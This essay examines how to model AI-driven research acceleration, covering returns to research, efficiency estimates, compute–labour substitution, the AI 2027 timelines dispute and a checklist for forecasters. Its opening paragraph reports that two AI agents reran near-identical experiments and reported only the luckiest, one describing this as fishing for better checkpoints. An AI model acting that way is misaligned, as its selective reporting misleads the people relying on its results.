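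Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's figure was 35% before correcting for how much its method slowed training, and its gain seems to have come from copying existing techniques. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs and reported the luckiest. In its notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as a way to "fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

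One method is a small sample, but the contrast with the speedruns matters when choosing k. If large improvements are harder for agents to find, a k based on the number of improvements in a speedrun will be too high. For example, suppose a pool holds 60 improvements of 1% that an agent can find and 40 improvements of 5% that it can't. The agent can reach 60% of the improvements but only 23% of the total gain.

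Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method from memory, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. An agent's finding rate therefore has to include both the chance that it thinks of an idea and the chance that it can make the idea work.

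## Checking a model against data on AI progress as a whole

Nobody keeps a log of every improvement to AI like the one the NanoGPT contest keeps for a single program. For a whole field, researchers usually have only two trends, one for efficiency and one for research input, the work that went into improving it. If both grow at steady rates, then under the standard growth equation the returns to research, r, equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

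Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives the figures for such a calculation. The efficiency of training language models grew about threefold a year, or 1.1 in natural logarithms. OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year (0.85 in logarithms) and its spending on computing grew 3.7-fold (1.3). If staff are the only input, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which is enough for software progress to accelerate by itself.

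But experiments also need computing, which takes up about two thirds of OpenAI's research budget. Under a standard economic assumption, computing therefore gets two thirds of the weight in research input. Research input then grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96, so counting computing as an input moves r from above the threshold to below it.

Estimates from other methods vary about as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists central estimates from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. The language model estimate comes from Ho and Whitfill, who measured research input for it by counting published papers. Its range is 1.07 to 3.21.

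### How fast efficiency grows

To measure efficiency, researchers need to know when two models are equally capable. No single test works for long, because old models score zero on hard tests and new models get everything right on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Each model gets a capability C and each test a difficulty D. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve in C − D and is 50% when C = D. Researchers can then compare a weak model with a strong one even if the two were never run on the same test.

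On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Tadepalli quotes 0.27 units a year as coming from more computing and 0.30 from better software. The computing used for training grew about 4.5-fold a year, so matching the software contribution with more computing would have taken roughly another fivefold increase each year. Epoch AI gives the paper's own result as an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year.

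Other estimates range from almost nothing to 60-fold. The last column of the table shows what each would mean for r if research staff grew by 0.86 a year, the figure Tadepalli uses.

| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, counting only changes that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
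| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running language models at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training language models, from the combined scale | 6-fold | 2.1 |
| Catching up with earlier models, low estimate | 16-fold | 3.2 |
| Catching up with earlier models, high estimate | 60-fold | 4.8 |

The two highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the minimum computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls. One commenter on the post objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to match them looks like an enormous advance in efficiency.

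That objection matters for a search model because a company can cheaply reach an old level of capability with methods others already had, without anyone finding anything new in the pool. The catch-up rate helps predict how soon smaller companies will match today's best models, but it is a poor measure of how fast research finds improvements.

The choice between training and running costs is harder. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on running costs, so Tadepalli gives half the weight to the 3.2-fold estimate, but that estimate comes from a small set of openly available models over a short period. Raw prices for a given level of performance have fallen far faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year, but they also reflect better chips, pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. An improvement can even move training and running costs in opposite directions.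 By one estimate, the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training computing, but these models cost much more to run.

Tadepalli's average also includes the lowest figure in the table, with a weight of one sixth. If he had left that figure out and divided its weight between the other two training estimates, r would have been 1.24 instead of 1.07.

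Dividing the growth rates also assumes that efficiency grows steadily. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best models' scores to April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. If efficiency growth had risen by 90% over two years, while averaging 0.92, the same staff growth would imply an r of 1.7 with λ at 1, and more with a lower λ. The r would be higher because research would have more than kept up with diminishing returns. But a sudden jump could also mean that reasoning models gave researchers a new stock of easy improvements, in which case no constant r describes the whole period.

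### Improvements whose value grows with computing

The lowest figure in the table raises a more basic problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

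Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain. In logarithms, the actual combined gain was about two thirds of the sum of the separate gains, so a modeller who added them would overstate progress even before considering scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared several sizes of the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, and the Transformer, the newer design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated to the scale of models in 2017 and estimated that the LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

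At the much larger scale of 2023 models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the better rule as correcting a single mistake. For a model trained with very little computing, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

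The Transformer doesn't fit the basic search model's assumption that each improvement gives a fixed gain. Companies have used about four times as much computing each year as the year before, and at that pace the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year even if nobody discovers anything. The same sequence of models shows no growth in efficiency when measured against an ordinary Transformer instead of an LSTM. An analyst can therefore find rapid progress or none, depending on which old model they choose for comparison.

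This matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed. Growth of 63% a year is 0.49 in natural logarithms. If 0.49 of Tadepalli's 0.92 came from using old discoveries at a larger scale, only 0.43 would be left when computing power stopped growing, and r would be 0.5 rather than 1.07. His figure mixes several kinds of measurement, so nobody knows how much to subtract, but the correction could be large enough to bring r below 1.

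A modeller can repair the basic model by giving each improvement two numbers, a gain g at some reference amount of computing C₀ and a slope s. Its gain at any other amount C is then

g + s × ln(C/C₀).

For the Transformer, the growth rates above imply an s of about 0.35, so a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies its advantage by about 2.2. Most improvements seem to have an s close to zero. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations since 2017 from a modern Transformer, it became less efficient by about the same factor at every size they tried.

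The slope also affects the search. An improvement with a small g and a large s helps a small model little, and might even make it worse. A team that tests its ideas on small models will tend to discard such improvements, so the rate at which it finds them depends on how much computing it has. But a laboratory that found a new one at today's scale would get a large gain without waiting for more chips.

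These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a quarter of the NanoGPT model's size. The two big changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25% in either direction, but the exact multiples could change a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test improvements in training data, which may explain part of the remaining gap between their figure of 3,360-fold and the earlier figure of 22,000-fold.

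### What counts as research input

Ho and Whitfill argue that headcounts, which seem easier to measure than efficiency, mismeasure research because ideas spill over from outside the group being counted. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network unchanged, and that idea owed a lot to work on computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff or of papers about language leaves out the people who did that work.

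If academic research belongs in the total, input has probably grown more slowly than the headcounts of leading companies suggest, because universities have been slower to add people and computing. Slower growth in input means a higher r. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by only about 23% a year. Dividing his 0.92 by that growth rate would give an r of 4.4.

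That figure is surely too high as a measure of what AI companies get from their own research, since much of the sector works on problems unrelated to making language models more efficient. Ideas from outside may also fail at the scale of the largest models. But Ho and Whitfill don't know how to choose the right group, larger than one company but smaller than the whole sector. Counting papers includes irrelevant ones and misses work that companies never publish, and there are no good records of how much computing power academics have used.

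Spillovers also make it harder to apply a measured r to the future. A company whose AI systems suddenly do 100 times as much research won't receive 100 times as many ideas from universities. If its past progress depended heavily on outside ideas, as progress in the NanoGPT contest did, the returns to its own research could be worse than the measured r.

### Whether researchers can replace computing

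In the calculation at the start of this section, computing grew along with staff. In a software intelligence explosion, only research labour grows. How much that helps depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another.

Suppose AI gives a laboratory 1,000 times as much research labour but no more computing power for experiments. At the start, computing power has two thirds of the weight in research and labour has one third.

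| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in effective research |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | none |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | about 170-fold |

If σ is below 1, the available computing limits progress, however much thinking researchers do. If σ is above 1, clever researchers can keep making progress without more experiments, for example by designing the ones they run better or choosing them more carefully.

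Ho and Whitfill use the middle case, where σ is 1. Doubling research labour alone then raises the logarithm of research input by only a third as much as doubling both inputs, which divides every estimate of r by three. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies respond by buying far more computing per researcher, computing and researchers are good substitutes, but if they keep the ratio nearly fixed, the two are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other.

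Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured computing by its raw amount. At that value, a company would respond to a halving of the relative price of computing by using six times as much of it per researcher. But the largest training runs were growing too, and researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of those runs. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing by the number of such experiments it allowed, they got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that computing and researchers can't substitute for each other at all.

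Both answers come from the same 27 observations. Computing became cheaper by the first measure but more expensive by the second, because experiments grew faster than computing prices fell. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem, since a company can use them to make its largest models more capable as well as its experimental ones, and the number of experiments it can afford at the level of its largest models stays the same.

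We can't tell from the data which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu took the 1:3 ratio of research computing to training computing at OpenAI in one year and applied it to every company in every year. That assumption prevents the number of large experiments from changing, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence gives some independent support to the second measure, because the most valuable changes they found were hard to recognise in small experiments. But most of the other changes were equally useful at every size they tested, so researchers could have found those in small experiments.

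A modeller should therefore run a search model with both values of σ. If they lead to opposite conclusions, more precise estimates of β won't help much.

### Experiments that could replace guesses

Ho and Whitfill think that analysts have already got most of what they can from historical data, and propose experiments instead. One is to retrain models with old and new algorithms on old and new data. If most progress has come from better data, they would consider an explosion less likely, although AI systems might also become good at producing data.

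Another way to check a model is to give researchers different computing budgets at random and compare how much they improve an algorithm. If σ is 1 and computing has two thirds of the weight, a researcher with four times the computing should make about 2.5 times as much progress. A much smaller difference would suggest that computing matters less than company budgets imply. But the result would be weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold change in labour, which is far outside the range that such an experiment could cover.

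They also want to know how often improvements found in small training runs work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a modest scale, but a full test requires training runs as large as the biggest in the industry, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate. One commenter doubted that such experiments would add much to ordinary machine-learning research, and would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks.

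### Early signs from inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish data on what their agents do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running models.

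These figures are evidence about how much of the work AI can take over. If 46% of all research took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be about 1.9 times as fast by Amdahl's law, compared with 1.3 times using the March figure. The real effect could easily be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and many tasks take longer than four hours. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of code and experiments.

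The success rate can't be used as k, the share of improvements that an agent can find, because an improvement may require several tasks in a row. If it takes five and the agent has an independent 46% chance of completing each, it completes all five only 2% of the time. The figures also provide no evidence about diminishing returns, because they measure work completed rather than progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring progress. METR had access to unreleased models and internal data. It concluded, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research had probably caused most of the acceleration. METR found no bottlenecks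 or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up.

This is better evidence than a survey of staff. In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was small and such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. But outsiders can't check much of the new assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

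If AI caused just over half of a doubling in pace, it made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. That speedup is evidence against a model in which agents only do work that doesn't matter. In the standard growth equation, though, it could come from 1.5 times as much research input if λ is 1, or 2.8 times as much if λ is 0.4. It also isn't enough to estimate r, because Anthropic's staff and computing power may have grown at the same time.

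In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd discusses rival explanations for an earlier jump in Anthropic's results. The company may have been catching up with competitors, or may have increased its training computing by an unusually large amount that it couldn't repeat. Reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the success or failure of their attempts, may also have started to produce general skills. In a search model, catching up would add nothing to the stock of known improvements, more computing wouldn't require any improvements, and general skills could raise the finding rate of every later agent.

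In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic used to train its models. If so, outsiders have underestimated how efficient those models are. If they had the right figure for a 2024 model but put a 2026 model's training computing at three times the true amount, an apparent sixfold gain in efficiency each year would really be more than tenfold. If they had overestimated both by the same factor, their estimate of the yearly gain would be unaffected.

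Kaplan's statement supports models in which software matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that software would keep improving with a fixed number of chips. The algorithms could be ones that become more valuable as computing grows, and Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for research. He also published Anthropic's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The record gives outsiders a more direct measure of one part of progress, but it leaves out gains from later training, and companies are hard to compare because the loss depends on which text they use.

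More data on inputs would help at least as much. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their computing between uses. A few years of those figures from several companies would replace the fixed 1:3 ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume, and let them test whether researchers need more large experiments as models grow.

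## Judging what a model's result shows

Suppose a modeller has an almost perfect record of effort and efficiency on one problem, and two formulas that fit it. Let x be effort, with x = 1 equal to all the work people have done so far. The first formula describes a pool with a ceiling of ten doublings of efficiency, searched at random with equal finding rates, and gives 10 × (1 − e^(−x)) doublings after effort x. The second has no ceiling and gives 6.2 × ln(1 + x/0.565) doublings.

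| Total effort | Doublings, with a ceiling | Doublings, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 (today) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 18.2 |

Up to today, the two curves differ by at most 0.07 of a doubling, or about 5% in efficiency, and few real records are precise enough to show a gap that small. With ten times the effort, the first formula gives a total gain of about 1,000-fold and the second about 300,000-fold. AI could increase effort that much if many faster copies replaced each researcher, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

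The formulas agree about the past, so more data from that period would hardly help to tell them apart. Further effort would help, because the formulas differ 1.7-fold in efficiency once total effort has doubled. A company going from one unit of total effort to ten would by then have spent only a ninth of the extra effort, so it could find out early which curve it was on if it kept measuring.

Models that fit real data about equally well can also give very different forecasts. The AI 2027 scenario came with a forecast based on METR's time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 measurements. The curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

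Titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, then drew six defensible curves without endorsing any. The table shows when a superhuman coder, an AI that can do an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than people, would arrive under each curve. One of the AI 2027 forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half, and another thought it would need a time horizon of ten years.

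| Assumption | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| An S-curve that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

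Some of these dates have already proved too early. In August 2026, the AI 2027 forecasters still expected full automation of coding to be months or years away.

### Numbers, equations and omissions

Davidson and Houlden, like Tadepalli, expressed their uncertainty by drawing a model's inputs at random. This covers only uncertainty about the numbers, because every draw uses the same *functional form*, or type of equation, and leaves out the same things. Suppose the modeller with two formulas uses the first and draws the ceiling from between 9 and 11 doublings. With ten units of effort, the gains range from about 500-fold to 2,000-fold, and no number of draws will produce 300,000-fold.

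The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, rebuilt its model and estimated how much each change moved the forecast. With median inputs, the new model predicts the superhuman coder about five years later than the accelerating version of the old one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes about one of those years to new parameter estimates, about one to slower projected growth in computing and staff, about two to modeling AI's help with research differently, and about one to counting the computing that experiments need, which the old model left out. The last two changes, which account for roughly three of the five years, were to the model's structure, so randomly varying the old model's inputs would not have shown their effect.

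The team found that these improvements had changed its views more than new evidence had. Kokotajlo, one of its members, thought that disputes about how to build the model mattered more than evidence about its parameters when modeling what happens after coding is automated.

Even when a model uses ranges for its inputs, those ranges can be too narrow. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper asked why they thought fundamental improvements to the brain's learning method could make learning 3 to 30 times as efficient, rather than 300 or three million times. Davidson replied that this part of the estimate was especially speculative and based on guesses by people with relevant expertise. He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

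The same reader worried that a 40-page paper with a simulation would look better supported than it was. Davidson answered that the model was only four lines of code, and that writing it down let others change the inputs and see how the results changed. He's right that the guesses would have been no better without the code. But the paper's headline probabilities, such as the 60% chance of three years' progress in one year, depend on the ranges he agreed were too narrow, so they are better read as the consequences of one set of guesses.

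A reader asked which data the AI Futures Model's rate of diminishing returns, β, came from, and why a rate from the past should still apply once AI does much of the research. Better historical data could help answer the first question but not the second.

### The dispute over AI 2027's timelines

In the accelerating version of AI 2027's timelines model, the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, after which the time horizon is infinite. The starting horizon doesn't appear in that sum, so, as titotal pointed out, the model would give the same date for an AI that could handle only nanosecond-long tasks.

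*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI is, not on the date. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings. By this rule, the first doubling takes 16 years, and the horizon takes more than 160 years to become infinite. This answers the nanosecond example well. It also means that the curve implies particular horizons for past years, which anyone can compare with what happened.

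Titotal made such a comparison for the part of the model that represents AI's help with research. When run backwards, that part implied that AI research was progressing 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

A programming error made research 3.1 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, instead of the 1.9 times the team had intended. Correcting it moved the median date nine months later. All the fixes suggested by two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, plus a few of the team's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler of the two published models, using Eli Lifland's inputs. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

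*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely a model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. The AI Futures Project also warns against relying too much on checks against past data, since METR's series is noisy and combines three sets of tasks. It adds that the corrected accelerating curve fits the past well partly by luck. A bad fit is still more informative than a good one. The bad fit here exposed a real error, while the two formulas for a pool show how little a good fit can settle.

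A second problem was the assumed ceiling on AI's scores. The team's more detailed model began with the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. To estimate that date, the team fitted an S-curve with a ceiling of 2.0. It reported that the ceiling hardly mattered because values from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar dates, but all of those values are above 1.5. As titotal noted, AI would never reach the target if the ceiling were 1.4. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve had almost levelled off already, which titotal didn't believe either. A ceiling is very hard to estimate before progress has clearly begun to slow. The team defended its choice as a judgement based on METR's estimates and on scores that people had achieved, and left RE-Bench out of the next model.

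The two sides still disagree about the accelerating curve. The AI Futures Project argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if a finite amount of computing and research can produce such an AI, the trend must eventually rise to infinity. The argument is reasonable if the length of a task means the time a person needs for it. But it doesn't show when growth will start to accelerate, and steady growth followed by a late jump would also fit the argument.

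Lifland's rough intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial once AI could do tasks lasting weeks or months. By that standard, the team's curve was too steep at shorter horizons, but he kept it because he couldn't find a better function that was about as simple. The choice of curve has a large effect on the forecast. In the December 2025 model, replacing accelerating growth with steady growth while keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs delays the predicted automation of coding from 2029 to 2034.

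### Whether a new searcher faces the same pool

Diminishing returns measured on human research show what has become hard for humans. Another reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper imagined a person who had memorised and understood the whole internet. This person would approach research from a new direction, and might find many ideas that were easy for them but that nobody else had been able to reach. The record of human research would then be a poor guide to how much progress that person would make in their first year.

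In the search model, suppose people find each of 100 improvements at a rate of 0.01 per unit of effort, and each of another 100 at a rate of only 0.0001. After 100 units of effort, they have found about 63 of the first group and one of the second. Judging from their record, only 37 improvements seem to be left. A new AI that can find every improvement at a rate of 0.01 has 136 left to find, so it starts out finding them faster than people did when the field was new.

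The argument's weak point is that the second hundred are invented. It gives a reason to distrust a forecast based on human research, but no reason to think that the hidden stock is large. An AI trained on human writing may also find the same things easy that people do, and the evidence so far tends to support this. In Prime Intellect's tests, almost every model found the same winning ideas, and in *IdeaTaste* the proposals that matched no human paper did worst. But these tests used existing models, and the argument is about much more capable ones.

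Davidson replied by measuring how much a slightly better researcher adds and extrapolating. In his example, a researcher one standard deviation above average is equivalent to three average ones and makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and each further standard deviation multiplies both figures by the same factors again. A tenfold speed-up then takes a researcher between five and six standard deviations above average, equivalent to about 500 average ones. He granted that in reality no number of average people might be able to match such a person, and hoped that the model's unrealistic assumptions roughly cancelled out. He also suggested checking whether the benefit of extra ability grows as one approaches the very best human researchers, as it should if new kinds of searcher find fresh low-hanging fruit.

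A more direct test would adapt a method ecologists use to count fish. People and agents would improve separate copies of the same program, and the overlap between their improvements would be used to estimate how many are available. If each group independently found 20 improvements and 15 were the same, there would be about 20 × 20/15, or 27, in total. If only two were the same, there would be about 200. When the same improvements are easy for both groups, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low, so a small overlap would be more informative than a large one. The agents would also need to be unaware of what people had already found, which proved hard to arrange in the NanoGPT speedrun.

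### What a simple model can support

In *Why Model?* (2008), Joshua Epstein, who builds social simulations, listed sixteen uses for models besides prediction. He pointed out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes, although it can't predict when and where the next one will happen. Epstein would say that anyone who imagines how AI progress will unfold is already using a model, but usually one whose assumptions nobody has written down.

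A simple model can show that an outcome is possible, as Kokotajlo's simulation of research projects did for an explosion with a fixed number of scientists. But that result is about an imaginary civilisation. In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden asked how such results can tell us anything about the real world. He answered that we generalise from the imaginary case much as we generalise from one real city to another, and with more confidence if the imaginary case could plausibly be real. By that standard, a program whose edits each save a few percent is a good basis for reasoning about the NanoGPT speedrun, while the grid of artificial mountains is a much weaker one for reasoning about AI as a whole.

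Building a model can also expose an assumption that nobody knew they were making. While rebuilding its model, the AI Futures Project found that the old one had no diminishing returns to software research. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled useful research, software progress would be twice as fast forever. With β at 0.5 and research otherwise growing steadily, the same doubling eventually makes software four times as efficient as it would have been, and then progress returns to its old pace. Changing a model's inputs may not reveal such an assumption. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had experimented with the AI 2027 code, and had even switched off the accelerating curve because it seemed suspicious, but hadn't noticed how strange the curve was.

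Using a model can also reveal inconsistent beliefs. While answering the question about the person who had memorised the internet, Davidson found that his inputs implied ten times as much effective compute would make research four times as fast. Two other estimates he found credible implied only 2.2 times. He concluded that he might have given too much weight to gains in ability. Both figures are uncertain, but he could see the conflict only by putting them into the same units.

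Finally, a model can show which measurement is most worth making. Tadepalli, for example, found that the rate of efficiency progress accounted for far more of his uncertainty than all his other inputs together. But the result depends on the chosen equation. In the opening example, someone who used only the formula with a ceiling would want to measure the ceiling more precisely, even though it might not exist. And if the answer depends mainly on a made-up number, such as the width of a technology tree, it is better to look at real research, as Greenblatt prefers.

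### Why dates and probabilities need more

To predict a date from a search model, we need to know how much effort will go into the search each year and what level of efficiency counts as reaching the milestone. In a very simple example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast in August 2026, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that the milestone needed a 20-fold speed-up. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

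If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date becomes November 2027. If AI currently makes coding only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date becomes spring 2030. The arithmetic is correct, but the date depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), the statistician Leonard Smith and the physicist Erica Thompson use "model-land" to mean a world where all of a model's assumptions hold. A simulation's probabilities are true in that world. They describe two ways to get from there to the real world. One is to test the model's forecasts repeatedly on data its builders hadn't seen, as weather forecasters do every day. The other is for experts to judge how far the model is likely to be from reality and to state that judgement openly.

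In December 2025, Lifland's model gave late 2030 as the median date for the automation of coding. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly because of mistakes he might not know about and possible shortages of data. Such adjustments can differ a lot between people. In August 2026, three forecasters used the same model with their own inputs and judgements and got medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

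The first way is harder because nobody has yet watched AI automate research. Near-term predictions provide a partial test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that, by the measures they could quantify, AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. This is useful evidence about the early pace, but it can't test the scenario's assumptions about AI systems that don't exist yet.

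A sharper test came in November 2026. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took the assessment to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. If a rival model had put it at 40%, the observation would favour the rival by at least ten to one. METR's estimate is uncertain, so the test is weaker than those odds suggest, but it is still evidence.

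Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace the best human researchers was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Selecting histories changes the model's parameter values but not its equations, so if the model predicted poorly because an equation was wrong, the remaining histories contain the same mistake. The team recognised this possibility and listed changes to the model, as well as to its parameters, among the likely explanations, but reached no firm conclusion.

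Agreement between methods can also mislead. In August, the team tried three ways of estimating how capable AI must be to automate coding, using time horizons, coding speed and revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But all three fed into the same model of how research progresses, so their agreement was no evidence that the model was right.

Forecasts also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August it was November 2027. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, but anyone who had planned around the first date would have lost two years of preparation time within eight months.

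These problems don't mean people should ignore the models. Titotal objected mainly to people basing life decisions on them, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's response gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school. A degree costs a lot now and pays off over decades, so ignoring advanced AI amounts to betting that it is far away. That seems right, but the decision depends on whether the chance of very advanced AI within a few years is closer to 10% or to 0.1%, and hardly at all on whether the median is August 2027 or November 2029. A rough model can help estimate that chance even if it is useless for choosing between those dates.

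### A checklist for builders and readers

1. Name the output and its unit, and put the equations in one place. "AI progress" could mean cheaper training, longer tasks or faster research. Readers should also check that the graphs come from the model. A widely shared graph of AI 2027's forecast showed a separate, simplified curve, which also contained a programming error.

2. Vary the form of the equation as well as the numbers. Include at least one rival that fits the record about equally well, such as a pool without a ceiling. Choose variations that could change the answer. A range of ceilings that all lie above the target can't show whether the ceiling matters.

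3. Hold back some data. Fit the model to the earlier part of the record and write down what it predicts for the rest before looking. Then run it backwards and compare the result with what people believed about the past. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the model is right, but failing them usually means that something needs fixing.

4. State in advance what would refute the model. If total effort doubles from today's level, the formula with a ceiling predicts a further fivefold gain in efficiency, and the one without predicts about eightfold. A builder who believes in the ceiling could announce that a gain above 6.5-fold would count against it.

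5. Report the range, including the results from different equations, and say which parts of it are guesses. Averaging the number of doublings in the opening example would give a gain of about 17,000-fold with ten units of effort, a result that neither formula predicts. It is more useful to report 1,000-fold and 300,000-fold separately, along with the assumption that leads to each.
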